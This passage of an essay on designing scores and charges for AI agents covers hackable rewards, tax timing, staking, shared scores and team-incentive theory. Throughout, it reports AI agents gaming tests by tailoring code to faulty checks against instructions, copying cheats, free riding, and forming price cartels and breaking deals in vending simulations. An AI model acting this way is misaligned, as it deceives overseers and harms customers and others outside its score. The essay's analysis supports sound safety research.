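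If A moves from the pond to the mixed policy in the last row, its score rises by 0.5 and welfare falls by 1.5, so the charge is hackable. Clean production still has the highest score, so a producer that finds its best policy does no harm, but a learning agent may stop before it gets there. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to lead to hacking. They cite experiments with deliberately imperfect rewards where hacking occurred in five of nine settings, and others where the true result first improved and then suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising. A charge that works early in training may therefore fail later.

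Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers have to limit either the policies an agent can choose or how hard it optimises. If the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies, a useful unhackable reward always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds an exception for the degenerate case where the policies all lie on one line when plotted by how often they take each action. But a designer can still pick the wrong reward. A charge on the pond alone is hackable even if A has just the three basic actions, because dumping downstream still scores higher than clean production even though it lowers welfare.

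Some designs, such as RECON, charge agents for harm that a monitor predicts using a model of possible side effects. If the model is wrong, an agent can choose plans that look harmless in the model but do damage in reality. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that such errors are practically unavoidable when the agent has a large range of policies. Restricting the agent to a finite list of policies doesn't guarantee safety either. The paper does derive a limit on how far ahead an agent may plan for a weaker guarantee to hold.

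The same problem arises in employment, where Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1991 that workers shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies their model to AI agents and predicts that the problem grows as agents get more tools. The number of things that can go wrong rises with the number of tool combinations, while the number of checks rises at most in proportion to the number of tools. Ten tools form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, so ten times as many checks would have to cover 110 times as many pairs. The prediction depends on each combination needing its own check, but a charge on the final damage to C's well, for example, would cover every combination of tools that poisons it.

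*Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (Aiersilan and Savitt, 2026) describes a companion experiment in which a simulated agent that kept modifying itself cut the cost of its interactions by 98% while the quality of its work declined. The agent still passed every pass-or-fail check. Aiersilan and Savitt detected the decline only with measures based on the estimated probability that each interaction was beneficial.

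### Harm measured at the wrong time

Agents can also exploit the dates on which a designer adds up what they owe. An early example is *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020), the simulation that preceded the LOPT tax planner. It modelled a small economy in which four learning agents gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses. A house earned between 11.3 and 22.2 coins, depending on the builder's skill. Each game lasted 1,000 steps, divided into ten tax periods. At the start of each period, a learning planner set the tax rates for seven income brackets, and at the end the agents shared the revenue equally. The planner aimed to maximise total income multiplied by a measure of how equal the agents' wealth was.

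By this measure, the learned tax did 16% better than the next best policy, a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. Compared with no tax, it raised equality by 47% and lowered total income by 11%. A later version of the study, *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021), reported a gain over the Saez formula of more than 12% with four agents and 8.6% with ten.

The agents still reduced their tax by alternating between periods of high and low income instead of earning a steady income. A two-period example shows why this lowers their tax when the rate on high incomes is lower. An agent earns 20 in total, either 10 in each period or all 20 in one. The table gives its total tax under three schedules.

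| Tax in each period | Income of 10 and 10 | Income of 20 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% on the first 10, 20% above that | 8 | 6 |
| 30% on everything | 6 | 6 |
| 20% on the first 10, 40% above that | 4 | 6 |

Under the first schedule, the agent with a steady income pays 40% on everything it earns. The agent that earns 20 at once pays 40% on only half of it and saves 2. Under the third schedule, an agent with uneven income pays 2 more. Under a flat rate, the timing of income doesn't affect how much an agent pays.

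The simulation matched this pattern. Zheng and colleagues found the alternation under taxes with lower rates on high incomes, but not under a version of the US schedule, in which rates rise with income. The learned tax had one of its lowest rates on income between 160 and 510 coins, and incomes between 204 and 510 coins were at least 64% more common under this tax than under the other policies. Uneven income also did little to reduce the agents' rewards, because these depended on accumulated money and labour.

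The learned tax still beat the alternatives, probably because the planner trained alongside the agents and could adjust its rates in response to their avoidance. The tax might have done better without the avoidance, so this result doesn't show that the avoidance was harmless.

The tax redistributed income and did not charge for harm, so the agents gained from timing rather than from hurting anyone. An income tax also leaves much harm untaxed. When Zheng and colleagues had people play a version of the game for money, some blocked others from the resources or trapped them in corners, and paid no tax for doing so. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the AI agents didn't do this because they could profit from trade, which the human version didn't allow.

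The timing problem also affects a charge for harm if the rate depends on how much damage an agent does in one period. Suppose each producer pays for its damage to the pond but never more than 5 a round. A producer that dumps every round gains 4 and pays 5 each time. If it can store its waste and dump two rounds' worth at once, it gains 8, pays 5 and comes out 3 ahead, while doing the same total damage. Without the cap, it would pay 10 and lose 2. If large discharges do more damage per unit than small ones, the rate should rise with the amount, and a producer that spreads its waste out to save money would also reduce the damage.

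### Charges that are too low

A charge is too low when the agent expects to lose less from it than it gains by causing harm. This can happen even if the designer knows the exact harm, because the agent may not be caught every time. Suppose a producer gains 4 by dumping in the pond, and the designer audits a quarter of all rounds and charges the full 5 for dumping. The producer expects to lose 1.25 to the charge, so it still gains 2.75 overall. The charge would have to exceed 16 to deter it.

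The agent must also be able to pay that much. Some systems therefore require staking, in which each agent leaves a deposit and loses some or all of it if it breaks a rule. With a stake of 10 and audits in a quarter of the rounds, a producer can expect to lose at most 2.5, less than the 4 it gains. The designer needs a stake above 16 or audits in more than 40% of rounds.

Aiersilan and Savitt compared several such rules in a simulated market. Each interaction between two agents received a soft label, an estimated probability *p* that it was beneficial. Its expected harm to others was (1 − *p*) × *h*, where *h* is the size of the harm if things go wrong. The agents followed scripts, some honest or cautious and others opportunistic, deceptive or openly hostile. The designer could tax interactions, audit them at random, require stakes, let reputations fade, look for collusion or make each agent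 bear a share of the expected harm. Another rule, the circuit breaker, temporarily froze an agent when its recent record became too harmful.

Aiersilan and Savitt compared seven scenarios, from a market without rules to ones with strict rules, colluding agents or deliberate attacks. Under strict rules, the average probability of harm in accepted interactions was 0.300, the same as without rules, and welfare was 40% lower. They attribute the lower welfare to governance. But the strict scenario also had one more opportunistic agent, one openly hostile agent and different payoffs, so the rules may not explain the whole drop.

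The runs in which they changed one rule at a time are better evidence. Staking was not among the rules they varied.

| Rule | Change | Probability of harm | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on interactions | None to 30% | 0.294 to 0.313 | 136 to 72 |
| Random audits | None to half of interactions | 0.299 to 0.300 | 112 to 107 |
| Fading reputations | None to 30% per period | 0.292 to 0.303 | 118 to 108 |
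| Share of harm each agent bears | None to all | 0.315 to 0.315 | 262 to −68 |
| Circuit breaker | Threshold from 0.80 to 0.35 | 0.327 to 0.300 | 147 to 109 |
| Circuit breaker | Threshold from 0.35 to 0.20 | 0.300 to 0.335 | 109 to 38 |

Only the circuit breaker clearly reduced harm. Lowering its threshold to 0.35 cut the probability of harm by 8% and welfare by 26%. Lowering it further made both worse.

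Aiersilan and Savitt suggest that the audits had little effect either because their deterrent effect had already reached its limit at low audit rates or because the penalties were too small. But they acknowledge that most of their agents followed fixed scripts and did not adapt to the rules, and no charge can deter an agent that doesn't respond to its score. The circuit breaker doesn't depend on the agent responding, because it removes the agent from the market.

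The fall in welfare from 262 to −68 is also less serious than it looks. The probability of harm did not change, and welfare fell by about 33 for every extra tenth of the harm that agents had to bear. This is what one would expect if welfare is the sum of the agents' payoffs, which includes harm to others only when an agent is charged for it. Both parties to an interaction are charged, so when each bears all of the harm, the sum includes it twice. Including it once gives a welfare of about 97, whatever share the agents bear.

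In a companion experiment, agents could improve their work after a rejection, and the threshold for accepting an interaction adjusted over time. When agents bore the full harm, harm was 34% less likely than under a fixed threshold, and welfare was much higher. This fits the idea that charges work only when agents can respond to them, although the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the charge from the effect of the adjusting threshold.

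Another scenario included agents programmed to stay just within the circuit breaker's limit. Welfare was 355, the highest of the seven scenarios, but the probability of harm was 0.353, and every run failed the study's safety criteria. Raising the penalty for crossing the limit would not have changed this, because these agents did not cross it. A charge on each unit of harm would have given them a reason to cause less harm.

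### How a loophole spreads

In all these calculations, each agent finds a loophole by itself. Agents that work together can also copy loopholes from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The agents worked on programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty, so a correct solution could not pass them all. The instructions told agents to report a task they could not complete and not to tailor their code to the tests. An agent cheated if it tailored its code anyway.

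When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions, which stated that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests. When agents working alone read this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Describing how the scoring worked was enough to make many agents exploit it, even though the same instructions forbade this.

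When the shared record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In a later comparison, 9% of GPT-4.1 agents cheated when the record held no accepted cheat and 86% when it held one. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the figures were 17% and 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. It is unclear how far this difference between models generalises. According to Vaid, *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

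Punishing the first offender only partly deterred others from copying the cheat. When the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw these cheats in the record also cheated.

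Vaid suggests that agents may take acceptance as permission, which would explain why labels matter so much. Vaid's second explanation is that the record also gives agents a working method, which would explain why they copy even rejected cheats. This is a problem for designers who publish charges and fines as a deterrent, because other agents can learn the method from the published case. Deleting rejected cheats from the record might prevent this, but Vaid has not tested it.

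Vaid also placed one permanent cheat in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours and no work was labelled as accepted. The share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. None of them cheated on a second problem. In a separate experiment with a single conversation, however, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem after seeing an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of those that had not seen one.

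Warnings from honest agents worked best when they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the system had not yet labelled the cheat, compared with 82% if it had already accepted it. In the networks, warnings held cheating to 12% instead of 30%.

These experiments show how a loophole spreads but not how much harm would follow, because nobody was hurt and the agents faced no charge. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of them. Hu and colleagues trained agents with rewards and found that cheating could spread from small open models to stronger commercial ones. It also led systems to send more tasks to the agents that cheated, which is a second way for the use of a loophole to grow.

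According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, Google DeepMind gave 100 agents 71 mathematical conjectures, and one agent found a flaw that the company had not planted in the program that graded the proofs. The method for exploiting it spread through the agents' shared library in 27 minutes. About a quarter of the agents began to audit the work of others, boycott it or file complaints. Vaid notes that they could report the cheating but had no tools to stop it.

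## What if all agents get the same score?

A designer can change whose results count toward an agent's score instead of adjusting the score with a charge for each action. The most complete version of this approach gives every agent in a group the same score. A more modest step is to stop scoring agents against their rivals.

### Ending relative scores

In most board games, the player with the most points wins. In a two-player game, this gives each player reason to distrust any deal the other offers, because whatever improves one player's chance of winning lowers the other's. With three or more players, two of them can both gain from a deal, but only at the expense of the rest. Some game designers have therefore proposed cohabitive games, in which each player tries to score as much as possible regardless of how the others do. One player might earn points for forests left on the board and another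 for fields. Their aims then conflict only partly, which gives them a reason to bargain.

This step restores producers A and B's common interest in a clean pond. They now have a reason to agree to keep it clean, but each would still gain by breaking the agreement.

The working paper *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmström, 1981) showed that competition between agents is valuable only for the information it provides. If a drought cuts the output of two producers, for example, comparing them helps to separate bad luck from poor work. A designer who can already observe how well each agent works therefore loses nothing by dropping the comparison.

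*Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) makes this change to the game Diplomacy. In the standard game, seven players lead European powers in the early 20th century, negotiate in private and fight over supply centres, each of which can support one military unit. The first player to hold 18 centres wins. Welfare Diplomacy has no winner and ends after a fixed number of years. Every winter, each player receives welfare points equal to its supply centres minus its military units, and it tries to collect as many points as it can. A player with five centres gets 0 points that year if it has five units and 4 points if it has one. Each unit therefore lowers its owner's score, but a player without an army can lose its centres to a neighbour that kept one.

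Mukobi and colleagues proved that peace can be an equilibrium on a simplified board with at least six players. Each player takes the neutral centre next to its home and disbands its army at the end of an agreed year. If anyone breaks the peace, the others seize that player's centres. The earlier they all disarm, the more points everyone gets. The plan fails only if they disarm two years before the final year, because a player can then seize undefended centres too late for the others to retaliate.

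Mukobi and colleagues also had language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, play ten-year games. The models took fewer centres from one another than in standard Diplomacy, and most achieved high welfare by disarming together. But they did badly against one or two players designed to exploit them. The researchers ran only one such test for each set of exploiters, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The theory does predict the weakness, though. Each player's score still counts only its own points, so peace is an equilibrium only if the other players punish an attacker.

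### One score for the whole group

When A and B share a score, dumping in the pond no longer raises the dumper's score, but dumping downstream still does. The group's best joint outcome is always an equilibrium, because the total is already at its maximum, so no agent can raise it by changing its own choice.

However, agents with a shared score can still be stuck in a worse equilibrium if they have to coordinate a change in behaviour to improve it. Suppose both producers are dumping in the pond, for a total of 10, and could connect to a treatment plant that works only if both use it. If both connect, the total rises to 12. If only one connects, it pays 1 without any benefit and the total falls to 9. Neither producer can raise the score by connecting alone, so both may keep dumping even though each would score higher if both connected.

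### Why a team cannot share money in the same way

Economists have studied the same idea as a question of pay. Holmström (1982) proved that no way of dividing a team's income among its members will get them to work the efficient amount.

Suppose that A and B restore the pond together. Each hour either of them works brings in 8, and working *t* hours takes effort worth *t*². That effort increases at a rate of 2*t* per hour, which reaches 8 when *t* is 4, so each should work 4 hours. The income is then 64, and 32 is left after subtracting 16 of effort for each producer. But if they divide the income equally, each receives only 4 for an hour of their own work and stops after 2 hours. The income falls to 32, and only 24 is left after subtracting effort. In a team of ten, each member would receive 0.8 for an hour of work and stop after 24 minutes.

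An unequal division doesn't help, because a larger share for A means a smaller one for B. More complicated rules fail as well, as a short proof by Border, in *Moral hazard in teams*, shows. Let *x*\* be the team's income when everyone works the efficient amount, and let *p*ⱼ(*x*) be what agent *j* receives when the income is *x*. Suppose that agent *j* works slightly less, so that the income falls by a small amount ε and the agent saves effort worth *c*ⱼ. It has no reason to do this only if

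*p*ⱼ(*x*\*) − *p*ⱼ(*x*\* − ε) ≥ *c*ⱼ.

The team observes only its income and can't tell who worked less, so the payments after a shortfall of ε are the same whoever caused it. This makes it possible to add up the conditions for all *n* agents. Since the payments always add up to the income, the left-hand sides add up to ε:

ε ≥ *c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ.

When everyone works the efficient amount, producing the last unit of income takes each agent one unit of effort. Each *c*ⱼ is therefore almost exactly ε, and the right-hand side is about *n*ε. With two agents, ε would have to be at least about 2ε, which is impossible, so at least one agent gains by working less.

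The proof depends on the team paying out its whole income. Holmström's remedy is to drop that requirement and add a group penalty that cuts everyone's pay when income falls short. In the example, each producer could receive half the income if it reaches 64 and nothing otherwise. If B works 4 hours, A keeps 16 after the cost of effort by working 4 hours too, and gets no pay if it works less. Both working 4 hours is therefore an equilibrium, in which nobody pays the penalty. But both doing nothing is also an equilibrium, because one producer alone would have to work 8 hours, at a cost of 64, to earn 32.

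Somebody outside the team has to enforce the penalty, because after a bad year the members would rather divide what they have than give it up. Holmström argued that this gives firms whose owners are partly separate from their workers an advantage over partnerships. But the owner shouldn't keep the forfeited income. If A works only 3 hours, the income is 56 and the members get none of it. An owner who keeps the 56 could pay A 30 to work that little. A would have 21 left after effort instead of 16, the owner would have 26 instead of nothing, and B would have worked 4 hours for no pay. To rule out such a bargain, the penalty has to be negative-sum, meaning that nobody receives the forfeited income.

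Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, found that Holmström's remedy can fail when agents dislike risk. Rasmusen also studied a "massacre" contract, which punishes all members but one after a poor result. The remaining member can receive what the others lose, so the whole income is still paid out. Of all contracts that pay out the whole income, this one achieves the efficient result in the most cases. If nobody knows who will escape, a cautious member fears the likely loss more than it values the small chance of a windfall. But an AI agent that maximises its average score values a random chance of receiving everything the same as an equal share, so Holmström's theorem applies again.

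The theorem also assumes that the team has only one measure of its output. Extra measures help because they narrow down who fell short. The economics paper *Joint Production in Teams* finds that a scheme can usually pay out the whole income and still be efficient if the number of separate output measures exceeds the total number of effort choices divided by *n* − 1. If each agent makes one effort choice, a team of two needs three measures, but a larger team needs only two.

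### Giving every agent full credit

Holmström's theorem doesn't apply to shared scores, because a designer can give the same points to any number of agents. A team with an income of 64 can't pay 64 to both A and B, but a designer can credit each of them with 64 points. An hour of work then adds the full 8 to the score of the agent that does it, so both agents work 4 hours, as would each agent in a team of a thousand.

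If the designer divides the score among the agents instead, Holmström's problem can return. An equal split among three agents would give each less than the 45% share that made looking up a danger worthwhile in one version of Malenfant's experiments. The problem arises whenever an agent alone bears a cost, such as Malenfant's fee for looking. If the group's total already includes all costs, dividing it doesn't change an agent's best choice, because whatever maximizes the total also maximizes a third of it.

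### Who earned the score?

Even with full credit, an agent that learns by trial and error has trouble working out what it did right. It repeats whatever it did before a high score. If ten agents share a score and contribute equally to its variation, then for any one agent, nine tenths of that variation comes from the other nine. The score can fall because a partner failed, even though the agent did its job well, or rise when the agent did nothing. Machine-learning researchers call this the credit assignment problem, and difference rewards are one way to address it.

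In *Aggregate in the Advantage, Not the Ratio*, Zhao and Li (2026) studied how many other agents' rewards should count when an agent learns. In one test, they placed 20 agents in a ring, where each agent's choice affected others up to four places away on either side. A learning signal that left out some of these neighbours' rewards was biased because it ignored some of the choice's effects. Including rewards from agents further away only added noise. The error was smallest when the signal covered roughly the neighbours that the agent could affect. This suggests that a designer should include the rewards of only those agents that an agent can help or harm, and should include all of them.

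Su, Sun and Yu (2026), in *The End of Reward Engineering*, go further and write that a team reward provides "no gradient for individual improvement". This is too strong by Zhao and Li's analysis. A team reward points each agent in the right direction on average, but it is noisy, so the agent needs more experience to learn from it.

In practice, some agents learn to contribute very little. A survey of training methods for teams of language models, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), lists free riding under a shared reward as one of five recurring failures.

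Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, measured this in a pair of agents that solved mathematics problems together. One agent planned and the other carried out the calculations, and an existing training method rewarded both for the final answer. To measure a message's influence, the researchers made the model ignore it and checked how much the next message changed. Both agents had substantial influence before training, but the second had much less afterwards. It often copied or summarised the plan and sometimes sent a blank message. The pair's score on MATH500, a standard set of problems, fell slightly, from 75.0 before training to 74.4 after it. An instruction not to give trivial answers raised the score to 75.6 but did not restore the balance of influence.

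Nothing in the second agent's reward penalized effort, so it wasn't idling to save effort. Zhang and colleagues traced much of the problem to the training formula, which divided the credit for an answer by the number of turns in the conversation. Each turn got half the credit in a two-turn conversation and a quarter in a four-turn one. Short conversations therefore had more influence on what the model learned, and early in training, conversations with an idle agent were shorter. Removing the division helped but did not fully solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues also rewarded each message for its influence on the next one, and the second agent for discarding its earlier work when that was useful. With all these changes, the score rose to 78.4. Rewarding influence is risky because a misleading message can be as influential as a helpful one, so the reward for a correct answer has to counteract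 this.

A much larger experiment worked without any individual credit. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained teams of a chief executive and up to eight specialists, all copies of one language model with 120 billion parameters, which communicated through a message board. They added up the team's reward and gave the same credit to everything any member wrote. Over 200 training steps, the average result on 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. On a test of olympiad-level proofs, the trained model scored 39.0% in a team and 23.8% alone.

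The agents also became more helpful. A specialist planned or offered to help a teammate in almost 60% of teams, up from 10%, and one member reviewed another's work in 67% of teams, up from 40%. One would expect this under a score that rewards a teammate's progress as much as the agent's own.

It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the shared score, because Zarov and colleagues did not have the computing power to train a single agent on the same tasks for comparison. When they let the trained model write as much on its own as a whole team would, it recovered about four fifths of the team's advantage but took about three times as long. They also penalised teams that hired fewer specialists than they were allowed, so the shared score wasn't the only reason to use a team. Such incentives can backfire. The survey of training methods describes lead agents that create helpers with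 nothing useful to do, just to collect a bonus for parallel work.

Noise was also a problem here. Each training step used 200 to 900 groups of attempts, and Zarov and colleagues are unsure whether the method alone would work for hundreds of agents.

Training on a shared score did not make the model cooperate in every other setting. Zarov and colleagues tested it in a public goods game, in which players can keep their money or pay it into a fund that benefits everyone. Players contributed an average of 49% of their money at training step 50, 81% at step 100, 31% at step 150 and about 50% at the end. When players could punish each other, average contributions stayed between 94% and 97% throughout.

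The model also became more cautious in a stag hunt, a game that poses the same problem as the treatment plant. Eight players each chose between a hare, worth a guaranteed 4 tokens, and a stag, worth more but only if at least six players chose it. The share choosing the stag fell from 98% to 56% during training. The agents' written reasoning referred more often to the safety of the guaranteed payoff, but it did not become more selfish. A designer therefore can't assume that agents will keep cooperating once they leave the team and its shared score.

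Another way to deal with noise is to add an individual bonus to each agent's shared reward. In *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, Urgun and Gungor (2026) had a language model write these bonuses for agents in Overcooked, a game in which a team prepares and delivers meals. Each agent's reward was the team's reward plus a multiple of its own bonus. An agent might then hoard ingredients to collect its bonus while the team delivers less. To guard against this, Urgun and Gungor trained agents with each candidate bonus but chose among the bonuses only by the team's result. In all four kitchens they tested, the teams delivered more meals than with the game's default reward. This method protects the team's result only in the kitchens where the designers test the bonus.

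### How much sharing is enough?

Agents may not need to share everything. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, calculated how much of its own reward each agent can keep before a social dilemma returns. In their scheme, each of *n* agents keeps a fraction *s* of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. If agent *i* earns *r*ᵢ in the game, it ends up with

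*r*′ᵢ = *s* *r*ᵢ + ((1 − *s*)/(*n* − 1)) Σ *r*ⱼ, summed over every agent *j* except *i*.

Their main example is a prisoner's dilemma with these rewards for A and B:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Without sharing, A gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever B does. With sharing, if B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 4*s* by defecting. If B defects, A gets 4(1 − *s*) by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperating is better in both cases if *s* is below ¾, so each player has to give away just over a quarter of its reward to end the dilemma.

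The pond requires more sharing than the prisoner's dilemma because the harm from dumping, 5, is only slightly larger than the gain, 4, whereas defecting in the prisoner's dilemma gains 1 and lowers the other player's score by 3. A producer that dumps keeps 4*s* of its gain and loses 5(1 − *s*) through its share of the other's result. Dumping is unprofitable when *s* is below 5/9, so each producer has to give away more than 44% of its result.

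Larger groups also need more sharing. Willis and colleagues describe a three-player version in which defecting still gains 1 and cooperating gives 1.5 to each of the other two players. Each player receives half of what another gives away, so each must give away at least 40% of its own reward. In another version, cooperating gives 3 to the next player in a circle and nothing to the third. Equal sharing again requires each player to give away 40%, but if each player shares only with the player whose choice affects it, 25% is enough, as with two players.

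An equal split, in which each agent keeps 1/*n*, always ends a social dilemma as Willis and colleagues define it. Every agent then receives the same fraction of the total, and under their definition each agent that switches to cooperation raises the total, whatever the others do. The treatment plant doesn't meet this condition, because the first producer to connect lowers the total from 10 to 9. Even with an equal split, there is still an equilibrium in which neither producer connects.

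A designer who writes all the scores can build this sharing into them, whereas independent owners would need a binding agreement and a currency that they all value equally. Keeping part of an agent's own result in its score may also make learning easier, since the other agents affect that part less.

### When scores are almost the same

*Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) gives an example in which agents with nearly the same score do as badly as possible, even though the results on partial sharing might suggest that they would do nearly as well as agents with exactly the same score.

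Two agents provide a service together, and each chooses a quality from 0 to 7 for its part. The service is only as good as its weaker part, so its overall quality is the lower of the two numbers. People care only about that quality. Each agent's score is the overall quality plus a bonus, which is 4 points for the agent with the lower number, or 2 points each if the numbers are equal. If both choose 7, each scores 9. The table shows A's score for the three highest qualities.

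| A's quality | B chooses 7 | B chooses 6 | B chooses 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| 6 | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| 5 | 9 | 9 | 7 |

If B chooses 7, A does better with 6 than with 7, because it loses 1 point of quality but gains 2 points of bonus. If B chooses 6, A also does better with 6, because the service can't be better than 6 and A earns half of the bonus by matching B. If B chooses 5 or less, 6 and 7 give A the same score. A therefore never does worse with 6 than with 7 and sometimes does better, so it has no reason to choose 7, and neither does B.

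Once 7 is ruled out, the same reasoning rules out 6. By choosing 5 instead of 6, A scores 9 instead of 8 when B chooses 6, and 7 instead of 5 when B chooses 5. Then 4 beats 5, and so on down to 0. The process stops at 0 because an agent that moves up to 1 alone loses its half of the bonus and doesn't improve the service. Each agent ends with 2 points instead of 9, and people get a service of quality 0 instead of 7. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that this is the only equilibrium and that typical learning algorithms would converge to it.

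A finer scale makes the scores look better aligned without solving the problem. If quality runs from 0 to 700 and the bonus stays at 4, an agent's score never differs from the overall quality by more than 4 points. But an agent that undercuts a partner that chose the same number still gains 2 points of bonus for every point of quality it gives up, so the agents still end at 0. The outcome depends on how the bonus compares with one step of quality, not with the whole scale. With a bonus below 2, undercutting such a partner would no longer raise an agent's score.

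Sharing scores equally also removes the reason to undercut. The agents always receive 4 points of bonus between them, so each gets the overall quality plus 2, no matter which chose the lower number. An agent that raises its quality first loses nothing, and both gain once the other follows. Partial sharing is less reliable. If each agent keeps between half and three quarters of its score, both choosing 7 becomes an equilibrium, but so does both choosing 0, and an agent that raises its quality alone still loses points.

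## Who protects those left out of the shared score?

When producers A and B share a score, they don't dump in the pond. But the pair still gains 3 for each producer that dumps downstream, because the loss of 8 falls on the resident, C, who is outside the shared score. Both therefore dump downstream, with the same outcome as under a ban on pond dumping. The pair scores 18 and C loses 16, so welfare is 2, compared with 10 when each producer has its own score.

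If the designer adds C's result to the score, dumping downstream changes the score by 3 − 8 = −5, so both producers stay clean. If the score counts only a fraction *k* of C's result, dumping downstream still lowers the score whenever *k* exceeds 3/8.

In Ng and colleagues' permit auctions, a shared score also harmed an outsider. The permit price fell to zero, so whoever would have received the auction revenue got none.

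### Agreements between agents with separate scores

Giving each producer its own score protects C only as long as A and B don't cooperate. If they meet round after round, each can base its behaviour on what the other did before. Suppose each dumps downstream as long as the other does, and switches to the pond for good if the other stops. A producer that stops first gains 1 in that round, earning 10 instead of 9, but loses 4 in every later round, earning 5 instead of 9.

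A and B could also use this threat to keep each other clean. A producer that breaks that agreement earns 10 instead of 6 in the first round and 5 instead of 6 in every later round. If each round counts δ times as much as the one before, the clean agreement holds only if δ is at least 0.8, while the agreement to dump on C holds if δ is at least 0.2. The harmful agreement is easier to keep because the producers earn more from it.

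A price cartel works the same way. Each seller keeps its price high because it expects the others to retaliate if it undercuts them, and customers pay the higher prices. Learning algorithms can arrive at this without exchanging messages. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) cites a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose in two-station local markets where both stations adopted pricing algorithms. It also cites two 2024 papers in which language models colluded, and the US Justice Department's 2024 lawsuit against RealPage, which alleges that the company's software helped landlords coordinate rent increases.

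Changing the rules of a market can sometimes help. Banchio and Skrzypacz disrupted collusion between algorithms in advertising auctions by charging the winner the second-highest bid instead of its own. But Ng and colleagues' auctions already used that rule, and the permit price still collapsed.

### Price cartels in Vending-Bench Arena

Andon Labs tests AI agents by having them run simulated vending machines. *Vending-Bench 2* describes the solo version, in which an agent starts with $500 and runs one machine in San Francisco for a simulated year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices, answers customer complaints and pays $2 a day for the location. Its score is its final bank balance. In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email and trade with one another.

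Each agent in the Arena still has its own score, so the test shows whether agents with separate scores collude, but not what a shared score would do. In at least one round, according to *Andon Labs*, a web page that summarises Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, the instructions threatened to shut down the less profitable agents, so the stakes also depended partly on how each agent's profit compared with the others'. The simulated customers and suppliers are outsiders in every round, since no agent's score includes their results.

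Cartels appeared in one round after another. In an early round, Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, as Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reported. Its successor, Opus 4.8, still joined cartels but less often, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in five Arena runs. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Fable 5 started every cartel, Opus 4.8 accepted some invitations and GPT-5.5 accepted none. In one run, Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered proposing a price agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". Fable 5 finished behind both rivals despite starting the cartels.

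Because five runs is a small sample, Andon Labs ran 24 more in other business simulations. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If both models were equally inclined to collude, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also had more opportunities to collude because it sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents, but the share of its emails that were about coordination was still more than double Opus 4.8's.

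The next round had six runs with Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3. Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, the first one began when GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks below $2.15 a bottle, when a bottle cost the sellers $1.50. Once the others had agreed, GPT-5.6 Sol cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and the next day it also cut its price to $2.14. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had broken the agreement first, then complained to the simulated management and demanded a penalty for Opus 5. The management accepted complaints but never acted on them.

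Over the six runs, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements with competitors, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. Opus 5 also tried to divide the market by type of product, and offered rivals wholesale discounts only if they kept their retail prices at levels it chose. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) gives a balance of $11,182 for Opus 5, but that figure comes from the solo test, not from these games.

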